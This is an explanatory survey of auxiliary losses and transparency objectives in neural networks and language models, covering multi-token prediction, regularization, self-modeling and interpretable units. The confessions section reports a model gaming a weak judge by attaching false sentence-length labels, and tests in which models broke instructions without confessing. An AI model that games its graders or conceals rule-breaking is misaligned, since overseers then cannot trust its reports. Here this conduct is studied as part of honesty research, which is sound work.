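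It is hard to know whether an explanation is right. When Llama refuses a dangerous request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder gave legal liability as the reason about half the time. Huang and colleagues found a concept supporting the decoder's explanation among the most active ones in 48 of 50 cases. This support is fairly weak, because the concept's description mentions full stops and references to future events as well as legal contexts and responsibility.

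Similar methods don't use the list of concepts. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model, the explainer, to answer a wide range of questions about another model's activations. In the version that *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes, the two models share all their weights, except that each has its own add-on. Training the explainer changes only its add-on, so the model being explained stays the same. But *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that fine-tuned explainers can have blind spots for particular concepts, so a concept may be present in the activations even though the explainer can't put it into words.

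### Separate rewards with shared weights

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that trains the same parameters with separate rewards for an answer and for a confession about that answer. After a version of GPT-5 Thinking has answered a user, it receives a system message requesting the confession. In it, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession for honesty alone, and this score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats and admits it therefore keeps the reward for cheating and earns another for the admission. In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the average probability that the model broke its instructions and didn't confess was 4.4%.

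The answer and the confession have separate rewards, but *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same weights produce both. The announcement's description of the objectives as entirely separate is therefore true only of the rewards. A training step that makes honest confessions more likely also changes the weights that will produce the next answer, so the two gradients can still conflict. Applying the confession reward only to the confession's tokens doesn't prevent this, because the gradient from those tokens still passes through the shared weights.

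The size of the effect on the main task is unclear. OpenAI made the right comparison, between the model and a control trained the same way but without confessions. But neither the announcement nor the follow-up by Barak and colleagues gives main-task scores for the two models.

In one OpenAI experiment, a model's answers became less accurate during confession training, but the confession objective probably wasn't the cause. OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to train both the answers and the confessions on writing tasks that required a set number of words per sentence. The model learned to label its sentences with the required count, such as "(12)", whatever their real length. Its confessions became more accurate over the same training. OpenAI attributes the fall in answer accuracy to the weak judge, which accepted the false labels.

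To guarantee that confession training doesn't change the model's answers, a developer could put it into an add-on that stays off while the model answers, as *Split Personality Training* does. Barak and colleagues like shared weights because the confession can then draw on the internal reasoning behind the answer. An add-on that reads the stored activations from the answer should keep much of that access. The training would still use compute, and Barak and colleagues hope to run it across all of OpenAI's production reinforcement learning and to increase its compute as total compute grows.

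### The Rashomon effect

Separation explains a model without making it simpler. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) argue that this brings back a trade-off, because a simpler explanation of one fixed, complicated function will generally fit it worse. They think a developer who can still choose the model often faces no such trade-off.

Their argument rests on the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001 after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains all of them:

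$$R(\varepsilon) = \{f \in F : L(f) \le L(\hat f) + \varepsilon\}$$

$F$ is the class of models we are considering, $\hat f$ is the model in $F$ with the lowest loss, and $\varepsilon$ is the most extra loss we will accept.

Rudin and colleagues illustrate this with data from FICO, an American credit-scoring company, used to predict from 23 features whether someone will default on a loan. Seven kinds of model reached accuracies between 69.7% and 73.8%, including an eight-layer neural network at 72.2%. A decision tree with only seven leaves reached about 72%, and an algorithm found it in 8.1 seconds. FICO had released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, and the organizers thought no interpretable model would be accurate enough.

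If the Rashomon set contains a fully transparent model, there is a limit to what a transparency objective can cost. Let $f^*$ be a model in the set with an auxiliary loss of zero, and let $f_\lambda$ minimize the combined loss. As long as the auxiliary loss is never negative,

$$L_{\text{main}}(f_\lambda) \le L_{\text{main}}(f_\lambda) + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}(f_\lambda) \le L_{\text{main}}(f^*) \le L_{\text{main}}(\hat f) + \varepsilon$$

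The main loss rises by at most $\varepsilon$, however large $\lambda$ is. In the one-parameter toy example, no such model exists, so the main loss keeps rising with $\lambda$.

There is a geometric reason to expect a simple model in the Rashomon set. Suppose every complex model lies within a distance $\delta$ of some simpler one. If the Rashomon set is big enough to hold a ball of radius $\delta$, that ball must contain a simpler model that is nearly as accurate as the best. A set with room for four separate balls contains at least four simpler models. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, suggest an easy check. If many standard methods score about the same on a dataset, its Rashomon set may well be large.

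*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traces large Rashomon sets to noise in the labels. If a model is wrong on 10% of examples and we flip 20% of the labels at random, its measured error rises to 26%, and the variance of its error (counting each mistake as 1) rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Higher variance makes overfitting easier, so analysts who check their models on held-out data switch to a simpler class of models, where good models make up a larger share. Semenova and colleagues confirmed this last step on 19 datasets.

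### Whether a transparent solution exists

This argument fits language models poorly. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, concedes that the effect may be weaker on problems without noise, and she counts vision and language among them. In vision, for example, a picture of a chair always contains a chair. Predicting the next token is noisy in one sense, since most passages could continue in several ways. But in this account noise favors simple models by causing overfitting, and Semenova and colleagues' bound on overfitting shrinks as the number of examples grows. This pressure toward simple models should therefore be much weaker for a language model trained on trillions of tokens than for a credit model trained on a small table.

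It might be possible to make a language model's units readable without raising its loss, as has happened in toy networks. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained small networks to recover 512 features from 64 numbers that mixed them together. Networks with 1,024 neurons reached the same loss at different learning rates, but differed widely in how many of their neurons responded to a single feature. In the most readable network, 503 of the 512 features each had exactly one such neuron. But this requires more neurons than features, and readability falls once a typical input contains more active features than the 64 numbers that encode it.

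In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. The circuits that carried out simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with similar loss. But at a fixed total number of parameters, more zeros meant a higher loss, so getting simpler circuits without raising the loss required more total parameters.

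### Whether training can find it

Even if a transparent solution exists, training may miss it. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures by repeatedly choosing the ones they liked, with no set target. A small network drew each picture by computing each pixel's color from its position. In one network that drew a skull, some individual weights had clear roles. Changing one altered the height of the mouth, and changing another made the skull wink.

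Kumar and colleagues rearranged this network into ordinary layers, reset the weights at random, and trained it by gradient descent to draw the same skull. The picture came out effectively identical, but changing any single weight now distorted it in meaningless ways. Ordinary training had missed an orderly solution that existed in the same architecture. The training had no transparency objective, so we don't know whether one would have helped. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) used AI models instead of people to make the choices. The one network it analyzed was less tangled than those from gradient descent, but its parts still didn't match features such as eyes or mouths.

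Jermyn and colleagues had more success steering training toward readable solutions. When they started every neuron with a negative bias, a constant that keeps it off unless its input is strong, training reliably found readable solutions with no increase in loss. Penalizing neuron activity directly worked about as well. On a harder task the bias wasn't enough, and they also had to raise the learning rate or reduce weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero. They tentatively think that no path of equal loss connects the readable solutions to the unreadable ones. If so, a transparency objective that starts late in training might have to temporarily worsen performance on the main task.

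A poor method of searching for transparent models can also make transparency seem to reduce accuracy more than it does. Breiman judged decision trees to be "good, but not great, predictors", but as Rudin notes, he was judging CART, a 1984 algorithm that builds trees by rules of thumb. Modern algorithms find small, accurate trees in seconds or minutes.

### Harder tasks leave fewer solutions

A model that solves two tasks must be a solution to each, so adding a task can shrink the set of possible solutions but not enlarge it. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) applies this to general-purpose models, arguing that the more tasks a model has to handle, the fewer internal representations will work. *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (2026) tested the idea by training models on geometry problems about 5,075 cities. Models trained on a single task developed internal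 maps whose shapes depended on the task, but models trained on several tasks developed similar maps, even when the models had no task in common.

This weakens the Rashomon argument for language models, which have to handle an enormous range of text, but doesn't refute it, because the remaining solutions could be transparent or opaque. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that for certain kinds of network, minimal solutions to hard tasks are the same up to a linear map. But a linear map can spread one unit's value over many units, so two networks can be equivalent in this sense even if only one has readable units.

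### The compute bill

The search is practical for credit data. Rudin and colleagues say that finding every good model takes much more computation than finding one, but that it usually takes only minutes for small trees and scoring systems. With language models, building even one transparent model takes a lot of compute. Gao and colleagues say their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as ordinary models of comparable capability, and they don't expect such models ever to reach the frontier.

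Researchers have also trained a sparse model to match an existing ordinary model layer by layer, with small networks translating between them, while leaving the ordinary model unchanged. In one test, they found the unit in the sparse model that tracks whether a piece of text opened with a single or a double quotation mark. When they changed that unit and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the text with the other mark. Doing this for everything a frontier model can do would cost too much, so the researchers suggest covering only a narrow range of important behavior, such as deception.

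## How an added loss can improve the main task

An auxiliary loss can help a model learn useful features that it would learn only slowly from the main loss. It can also act as a regularizer and reduce overfitting. Better features can help even when training data are plentiful, but regularization helps little if the model isn't overfitting.

### Learning from a related task

Rich Caruana made the classic case for joint training in *Multitask Learning* (1997). One of his networks predicted which pneumonia patients were at high risk of dying. Doctors need this prediction before the lab results come back, so the results can't be an input. But past patients' records contain them, so Caruana trained the network to predict them as extra outputs. To do that, its shared layer had to represent facts about a patient's condition that also affect the risk of death, and the risk predictions improved.

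An added loss can improve the main task through a mechanism Caruana called "eavesdropping". A feature may be useful for two tasks but much easier to learn from one of them. Once training on that task has produced the feature in a shared layer, the model can use it for the other task too.

Wu and colleagues, in *Understanding and Improving Information Transfer in Multi-Task Learning* (2020), use linear models to study when training on one task helps another. In their simplest case, two tasks share a single vector of input weights, and the model multiplies the result by a separate number for each task. If the correct weights for the two tasks point in the same direction, examples of either task improve the shared vector. But two tasks with nearly the same correct weights can still interfere if their inputs vary along different directions, which Wu and colleagues measure with what they call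 task covariance.

Sharing also requires limited capacity. If the model had two shared vectors, each task could use one and learn nothing from the other task. *Surround-View Cameras based Holistic Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2022) draws from this work the rule of thumb that the shared part should have less capacity than the separate single-task models combined. A larger network reduces competition between two losses, but by the same reasoning it can remove the tasks' need to share.

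In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2020), Standley and colleagues trained networks on combinations of vision tasks, such as estimating depth and finding edges. Some combinations improved performance and others hurt it, and the pattern changed with network size and the amount of data. We therefore can't tell from two tasks alone whether they will help each other.

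### Predicting several tokens ahead

The best-studied auxiliary loss of this kind in language models is multi-token prediction. At each position, the model predicts the next $n$ tokens instead of only one:

$$L = -\sum_t \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(x^{t+i} \mid x^{\le t})$$

The terms with $i = 1$ are the ordinary main loss, and the rest are auxiliary. In *Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction*, Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues (2024) gave each of the $n$ predictions its own head on top of a shared network. For every head they added, they removed a layer from the shared network, so the models they compared had the same number of parameters.

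They trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of computer code. The auxiliary loss made small models worse at programming and large ones better. At 13 billion parameters, the multi-token model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of short programming problems. The number of tokens mattered too. These are the percentages of problems that 7-billion-parameter models solved in one attempt after training on 200 billion tokens of code:

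| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS (introductory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

Predicting four tokens was best on MBPP and HumanEval but worst on APPS. Results were weaker on ordinary text. With 7-billion-parameter models, predicting two tokens did not change the average score on six standard benchmarks, and predicting four lowered it slightly. In school mathematics, the two-token model did better than the next-token model after 200 billion tokens of training but worse after 500 billion.

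In a smaller experiment by Gloeckle and colleagues, an auxiliary loss helped only when models were failing to learn a feature from the main loss. They trained models on children's stories and tested them on stories in which every character had an invented name, two tokens long. After a name has appeared once, a model can predict its second token by finding the earlier occurrence and copying what followed. Models with up to 30 million parameters (not counting embeddings) learned this skill, called induction, far better when the auxiliary loss trained them to predict two tokens at a time. At 100 million parameters and above, the advantage disappeared, and the auxiliary loss even hurt performance on this test. Mixing the stories with a larger collection of books, from which models learn induction early, also removed the advantage in all but the two smallest models.

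Gloeckle and colleagues suggest that larger models benefit in the same way on harder kinds of reasoning. Some tokens are choice points that decide how the rest of a text will go. With four-token prediction, ten loss terms predict a token after a given choice point from a position before it, while next-token prediction has only one such term. All ten are hard to get right unless the model can anticipate the choice, so training puts more weight on anticipating it. They offer this as speculation, and their experiments on real code don't test it directly.

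DeepSeek used a version that predicts one extra token. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares models with and without it at two sizes, 15.7 billion and 228.7 billion parameters. In the larger model, the HumanEval score rose from 44.5% to 53.7%, but HumanEval has only 164 problems, so that is about 15 more solved. The MBPP score rose by just 0.6 points, and the score on MMLU, a set of exam questions, fell from 67.5% to 66.6%. Averaged over the nine benchmarks in the comparison, the gain was 1.8 points for the larger model and 2.6 for the smaller. The benefit therefore doesn't always grow with size, but the smaller model was trained on more than twice as much text, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

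### Costs in small models

*Efficient Pre-Training with Token Superposition* (2026) describes the benefit of multi-token prediction for smaller models as limited. *KORMo* (2025), which documents the development of a Korean and English language model, reports a trial with 1.33 billion parameters and 60 billion tokens in which multi-token prediction lowered the average benchmark score from 43.4 to 41.4. The score on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, fell by 16 points. The developers dropped multi-token prediction after the trial.

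Size alone probably doesn't explain so large a drop. Teoh (2026), in *Multi-Token Prediction Done Right*, trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model with the same style of multi-token prediction, and its ARC-Easy score fell by only 0.4 points. Teoh also trained a baseline at each of four sizes, which makes it possible to see whether interference shrinks as models grow. The main loss appears here as perplexity, and the multi-token models predict three extra tokens:

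| Parameters | Next token only | Multi-token | Increase | Soft-MTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 million | 15.23 | 15.98 | 4.9% | 15.95 |
| 332 million | 13.07 | 13.60 | 4.0% | 13.55 |
| 689 million | 11.44 | 11.83 | 3.4% | 11.72 |
| 1.2 billion | 10.57 | 10.89 | 3.0% | 10.74 |

The auxiliary loss makes next-token prediction worse at every model size, but by less in larger models. Its other effects are mixed. After further training on code, the 1.2-billion-parameter multi-token model solved 40.9% of HumanEval problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 39.0% for the baseline. After further training on mathematics, it did slightly better on one test and slightly worse on another. The comparison also favors the auxiliary loss, because all the models trained on the same amount of text even though the extra predictions used 26% more compute per token. With equal compute, the baseline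 could have trained on 26% more text.

Teoh explains the harm by splitting the auxiliary gradient in two. Let $p$ be the probability that an extra head gives to some token, $q$ the probability that the model's own next-token head gives it once the model has read up to that point, and $x$ equal to 1 if the token really occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The error that drives the gradient is

$$p - x = (p - q) + (q - x)$$

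Suppose the extra head gives a token a probability of 30%, the next-token head later gives it 60%, and the token occurs. The extra head's error of −0.7 (0.3 − 1) then splits into −0.3 (0.3 − 0.6) and −0.4 (0.6 − 1). Training on the −0.3 part brings the early prediction closer to what the model will predict with more context. The −0.4 part remains even with that context, and much of it comes from chance in which token occurred.

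The gradient of a single auxiliary loss can have one part that helps the main task and another that interferes with it. In Teoh's measurements, a step along the first part lowered the next-token loss, while a step along the remainder raised it. The remainder made up about 80% of the auxiliary gradient that reached the shared network. Teoh's method, Soft-MTP, keeps the remainder out of the shared network and the extra heads. At 1.2 billion parameters, this roughly halves the increase in perplexity, and the model averages 57.3% accuracy across benchmarks, compared with 56.8% for the next-token baseline.

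*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) uses an easier auxiliary task, in which the model ranks upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear. This requires only one additional output layer. The paper reports gains that increase with model size, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

According to Teoh, many recent models use multi-token prediction, including DeepSeek-V4, GLM-5 and Kimi K3. This is only limited evidence that the method improves the main task, because the extra heads also make a finished model faster, which would be reason enough to use them even if the model's answers were no better. The heads draft several tokens with little computation, and the model then checks the drafts all at once. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 accepts 80% to 90% of the drafted second tokens and generates text 1.8 times as fast.

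### Reducing overfitting

A regularizer can improve performance without teaching the model anything about the task. Suppose we want to estimate a quantity whose true value is 1 from $n$ noisy readings, each with a variance of 4. Their average, $\bar{x}$, has an expected squared error of $4/n$. Now we penalize large estimates by choosing the $m$ that minimizes $(m-\bar{x})^2 + m^2$. The answer is $m = \bar{x}/2$. Halving the average makes the estimate 0.5 too low on average but divides its variance by four, so the expected squared error becomes

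$$0.5^2 + \frac{1}{4}\cdot\frac{4}{n} = 0.25 + \frac{1}{n}$$

| Readings | Error without the penalty | Error with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 12 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.25 |

With four readings the penalty halves the error, but with 400 it makes the error 25 times as large. A weaker penalty would avoid this harm but bring almost no benefit, since the best possible multiplier for 400 readings is about 0.99, which reduces the error from 0.0100 to 0.0099. The penalty also has to pull the estimate toward a suitable value. If the true value were 10, halving the average of four readings would raise the expected error from 1 to 25.25.

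A developer who uses the added loss only as a regularizer can lower its weight $\lambda$ as the dataset grows, but one who wants transparency may not be able to, because lowering $\lambda$ can also make the model less transparent.

Language models usually train on most of their pretraining text only once or a few times. Because each batch is largely new to the model, lowering the loss on it also tends to lower the loss on unseen text, and a regularizer has little memorization to prevent. An auxiliary loss that only regularizes should therefore produce small gains at best.

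Regularization matters a great deal when text is scarce. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models repeatedly on a small, fixed amount of text and found that the best weight decay was about 30 times as strong as usual. Because ordinary weight decay can provide much of the regularization needed, a transparency objective would have to beat well-tuned weight decay before we could credit it with an improvement of its own.

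Gloeckle and colleagues found that multi-token prediction had a smaller advantage in a run that repeated the training text. On MBPP, the four-token model was 3.8 points ahead after less than one pass through the training data and 2.4 points ahead after four passes. If the method worked mainly by reducing overfitting, its advantage should have grown with repetition. Four passes is not many, and the longer run also used five times as many tokens in total, but the result still fits better with feature learning.

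### Why joint training favors shared features

Regularization can itself lead a model to use the same features for both tasks. Lippl and Lindsey (2023, *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*) show this with a simplified network in which each input feature passes through its own hidden unit. The network multiplies the feature by a weight $w$, then by $v_{\text{aux}}$ for the auxiliary task and $v_{\text{main}}$ for the main one. The feature's overall coefficients are therefore $\beta_{\text{aux}} = w v_{\text{aux}}$ and $\beta_{\text{main}} = w v_{\text{main}}$.

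Many settings of the weights fit both sets of training examples perfectly. Lippl and Lindsey ask which of them has the smallest sum of squared weights. For one feature, the sum is $w^2 + (\beta_{\text{aux}}^2 + \beta_{\text{main}}^2)/w^2$, and with the best choice of $w$ it comes to

$$2\sqrt{\beta_{\text{aux}}^2 + \beta_{\text{main}}^2}$$

If the main task needs a coefficient of 0.5 on a feature that the auxiliary task doesn't use, the penalty is 1. If the auxiliary task already uses the feature with a coefficient of 1, the extra penalty is only $2(\sqrt{1.25} - 1)$, or about 0.24. A bias toward small weights therefore favors reusing the auxiliary task's features. It also limits how many new features the main task adds, because each one adds a penalty proportional to its coefficient.

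Lippl and Lindsey tested this on artificial tasks, each using 40 of 1,000 possible features. When the tasks had 20 or 30 features in common, joint training generalized better than training on the main task alone. This makes the capacity condition of Wu and colleagues less strict, because a large network that could use separate features for each task will still tend to share them if training favors small weights.

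The formula describes an explicit penalty on the weights, but Lippl and Lindsey use it to approximate implicit regularization, the preference for simple solutions that arises from training itself. They point to simpler networks with a single output, where gradient descent from very small starting weights finds the corresponding solution.

They also prove that this preference has a limit. The penalty for using a feature in the main task grows roughly as a power of its main coefficient. A power near 1 favors using a few features, and a power near 2 favors using many. The penalty also changes as a power of the auxiliary coefficient, and the more negative that power is, the more training favors features that the auxiliary task uses. The two powers always add up to 1 (they are about 1.71 and −0.71 when the two coefficients are equal), so the more strongly training favors the auxiliary task's features,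 the less it narrows them down to the few that the main task needs. In the experiments, joint training gave little extra benefit when the main task used only a small part of the auxiliary task's features.

An auxiliary task helps less when its features only resemble the main task's than when they match exactly. Lippl and Lindsey tested two tasks whose features had a cosine similarity of 0.9. Joint training beat training on the main task alone only when main-task examples were very scarce, because the network learned separate units for the two versions of each feature. Training on the auxiliary task first and the main task afterward worked better, because existing units could shift toward the main task's features. Concepts that people choose may also only resemble the features that predict best, which could limit how much a model gains from learning them.

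The theory covers small networks, and the evidence from larger ones is mixed. Lippl and Lindsey trained image classifiers to distinguish two of the 100 categories in a standard photo dataset, with classifying the other 98 as the auxiliary task. Joint training helped a convolutional network but not a vision transformer, which is closer in design to a language model.

### Networks that predict their own activations

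The auxiliary tasks so far contain information about the outside world, such as lab results or upcoming words. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, tried one that doesn't. They trained networks to classify inputs and, at the same time, to predict some of their own activations. They expected the networks to become simpler, since simpler activations are easier to predict. The loss was

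$$L = w_c L_c + \frac{w_s}{n}\lVert\hat{a} - a\rVert^2$$

where $L_c$ is the classification loss, $a$ the list of $n$ activations to predict, and $\hat{a}$ the network's prediction of them. Training can lower the second term by improving the predictions or by changing the activations themselves.

Premakumar and colleagues measured complexity in two ways, after removing the self-modeling outputs so that all networks had the same structure. One was the standard deviation of the final layer's weights, which is smaller when more weights are close to zero. The other was the real log canonical threshold (RLCT), which measures the effective number of parameters around a trained solution. The RLCT equals half the number of parameters at an ordinary bowl-shaped minimum, and is lower if the weights can change in some directions without affecting the loss.

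They ran each setting ten times on three tasks:

| Task | Network | Self-modeling weights | Complexity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | One hidden layer of 64, 128, 256 or 512 units | 1, 5, 10, 20, 50 | Lower on both measures, except where training failed | Little change, except where training failed |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | ResNet-18 with an added hidden layer | 0.5, 1, 2 | Lower on both measures | No improvement |
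| IMDB (film reviews) | Word embeddings and one hidden layer | 100, 500 | Lower on both measures | Slightly higher |

A higher self-modeling weight generally meant a lower RLCT. On MNIST and IMDB, the spread of the final-layer weights also tended to fall as the self-modeling weight rose, but there was no steady trend on CIFAR-10.

On MNIST, the two smallest networks did not learn to classify digits well when the self-modeling weight was 20 or 50. Their RLCT values were also meaningless, because RLCT is measured around a solution and training had not reached one. Larger networks did not have these problems at the same self-modeling weights, as we would expect if the two tasks were competing for capacity.

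The small gain on film reviews may be a regularization effect. The network's word embeddings alone had about 6.4 million parameters, and it trained for 500 passes over 25,000 reviews, so it could easily have overfit. On the two image tasks, the networks became simpler by both measures without becoming more accurate.

Premakumar and colleagues estimated the RLCT values by letting the weights move randomly near the trained solution. They chose the sampling settings by judging the loss curves by eye, and a standard check on the sampling gave low values. Comparisons within a task are more trustworthy than the absolute numbers, because all the networks for a given task went through the same procedure.

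### Whether ordinary regularization would do the same

Premakumar and colleagues report no comparison with weight decay or with a direct penalty on activations. This matters because their loss acts much like an activation penalty early in training. In the MNIST and IMDB networks, the final layer reads the same activations that it has to predict. If we leave out constant terms, its prediction is $\hat{a} = Wa$ for some matrix of weights $W$, and the self-modeling loss is

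$$\frac{w_s}{n}\lVert (W - I)\,a \rVert^2$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which copies its input. At the start of training $W$ is small, so the loss is close to $w_s\lVert a\rVert^2/n$, a plain penalty on the size of the activations. Later, $W$ can move toward $I$, and the pressure on the activations fades. If $W$ reached $I$, the network would predict itself perfectly without being any simpler.

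Selective shrinkage, in which an activation penalty silences units that the classifier hardly needs, could plausibly explain the results. If a unit goes silent early, its output weights stay near their small starting values and no longer affect the loss, which would lower both complexity measures. Shrinking all the activations equally wouldn't explain the results, because a network that halved every activation would have to double its output weights to make the same predictions, and Premakumar and colleagues found a narrower spread of weights. The published experiments can't rule out selective shrinkage.

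Weight decay could certainly reproduce the narrower spread of weights, because it pushes weights toward zero directly. It is not clear whether it would lower the RLCT as much at the same accuracy. A fair test would be to tune weight decay, an activation penalty and self-modeling separately, then compare the networks at equal accuracy. Training a network to predict a different network's activations would show whether the effects depend on it predicting its own.

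A lower RLCT also doesn't show that a person can understand the network. Premakumar and colleagues suggest that self-modeling makes a network easier for others to predict, but they did not measure this.

### A related objective in language models

No one seems to have published a replication of the self-modeling study in a language model. The most similar method comes from *NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), short for "next implicit token prediction". At each position, the model uses its final-layer activations to predict the activations of one of its own early layers at the next token. These early activations represent the next token in its context, so they carry more information than the token's identity alone.

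In a mixture-of-experts model with 9 billion parameters, the method raised the average over 13 benchmarks from 40.3 to 42.9 and added about 2% to training compute. Zhang and colleagues also compared several auxiliary objectives in a 3-billion-parameter model, using the average of five benchmarks:

| Auxiliary objective | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 21.10 |
| Predict early-layer activations at the next token | 23.58 |
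| Predict early-layer activations at the current token | 18.75 |
| Make different tokens' activations less similar | 20.79 |

The gain can't come from the model shrinking its activations to lower the auxiliary loss. Zhang and colleagues block the gradient to the early activations that serve as targets, so the auxiliary loss can't make them easier to predict. The loss also depends only on the angle between prediction and target, so shrinking either one doesn't reduce it.

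Predicting activations at the current token is the closest of these objectives to self-modeling, and it made the model worse. The model learned that task almost perfectly, but learned nothing from it about what comes next. When Zhang and colleagues kept the next-token target but used squared error, as Premakumar and colleagues did, training became unstable and the average fell to 19.38. The generic regularizer in the last row didn't help either, as we would expect when text is plentiful. The gain depended on predicting something about the next token, which suggests that it came from better features. These results don't support the idea that self-modeling itself improves a language model.

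## Penalties that make individual units readable

One way to make a network readable is to restrict what each unit can compute and penalize values that are hard to interpret. This is more direct than simplifying the network, as self-modeling did, because a simpler network isn't necessarily one a person can read.

Many ordinary units are hard to read because they respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network has more features to represent than it has units, so it spreads features over overlapping groups of units. If that is right, restricting each feature to its own unit should hurt performance, because the network can then represent fewer features.

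### An early attempt: Softmax Linear Units

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing the activation function, the step that turns a unit's weighted input into its output. Their function multiplies a layer's inputs $x$ by their softmax, a set of positive weights that add up to 1 and go mostly to the largest inputs:

$$\text{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \text{softmax}(x)$$

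The input vector (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, while (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼). A feature therefore loses much more of its strength when it is spread over many units than when it occupies one.

With this change alone, models performed like ordinary models 30% to 50% smaller, and larger models lost more. Elhage and colleagues then normalized the function's output, rescaling the whole list of values to a standard size, which brought performance back to about that of ordinary models. In blinded tests, people could quickly find an explanation for 60% of the units, up from 35% in ordinary models, though the gain was smaller in the largest models.

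The normalization may have helped partly by undoing the restriction. If a feature spread over many units shrinks to a quarter of its size, normalization can scale it back up for the next layer to use. But people inspected the values before normalization, where such a feature looks negligible. Elhage and colleagues warn that their method may make some features readable while making others harder to find.

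### Units between 0 and 1

Most language models are transformers, which alternate between attention layers and feed-forward layers. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately. A conventional feed-forward unit applies a function such as GELU to a weighted sum of its inputs. GELU leaves large positive sums almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero, so the unit's value has no upper limit and no fixed meaning.

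Oskin (2026), in *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer*, replaced some of these units with pairs. Each pair computes two weighted sums and passes them through a sigmoid, a function whose output always lies between 0 and 1. The results, $A$ and $B$, are called operands, and each stands for the degree to which some feature is present. The pair then outputs two products:

$$A \cdot B \;\;(\text{"A and B"}), \qquad A \cdot (1-B) \;\;(\text{"A and not B"})$$

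With $A = 0.9$ and $B = 0.2$, the outputs are 0.18 and 0.72.

A pair uses as many parameters as two GELU units but has less capacity. Its outputs always add up to $A$, so they carry one independent feature and one product, while two GELU units can carry two independent features. Oskin gave the pairs a quarter of the feed-forward budget in a model with 125 million parameters and compared it with an all-GELU model. He measured perplexity on held-out text and accuracy on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one:

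| Passes through the training text | Perplexity, GELU | Perplexity, with pairs | BLiMP, GELU | BLiMP, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.00 | 19.11 | 80.7% | 78.8% |
| 2 | 18.32 | 18.36 | 82.3% | 79.0% |

Perplexity is only slightly worse, but the grammar gap grows with training. Perplexity may have held up partly because most pairs stopped working as pairs. Oskin found that beyond the first layer, $B$ settled near 0.5 and carried little information. At $B = 0.5$, both outputs equal half of $A$, so the pair acts as one ordinary unit with an unused second operand.

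The same restriction helped when Oskin trained small feed-forward networks to detect whether a list of bits contains an odd number of ones. With one layer, the bounded pairs handled lists of 8 bits, while GELU units handled lists of 6. With four layers, the lead shrank to 8 bits against 7. He thinks next-token prediction rarely requires this ability.

Many of the grammar errors involved words that depend on something earlier in the sentence, a dependence the pairs can't detect. When Oskin added bounded units with a short memory, the grammar gap closed with one pass through the text and halved with two. Some of these units were easy to read. For example, one kind responds to a comparative such as "more" and stays on for a token or two, which helps the model predict "than".

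### The crispness penalty

A reader can't tell from an operand stuck at 0.5 whether a feature is present or absent. In his main experiments, Oskin uses bounded operands in both the feed-forward and attention layers and applies his crispness penalty, $\lambda \sum v(1-v)$, to each operand's value $v$ on each token. The penalty is small, with $\lambda = 0.003$. A value of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum, and a value of 0.1 or 0.9 adds 0.09.

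Oskin counts an operand as legible if, on held-out text, more than half of its values lie within 0.1 of 0 or 1 and its variance is at least 0.003. The variance condition shows that the operand responds to the input. An operand whose values are all exactly 0 or 1 meets this condition if it is on for about 3 tokens in 1,000.

This test is easy to pass, and it doesn't measure whether anyone can say what the operand detects. For example, an operand that is 0 on 60% of tokens and 0.12 on the rest would pass, although it never gets close to the value for "present".

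### How the penalty kills units

Let $\mu$ be an operand's mean value over many tokens and var its variance. Since $\text{var} = E[v^2] - \mu^2$, the average penalty is

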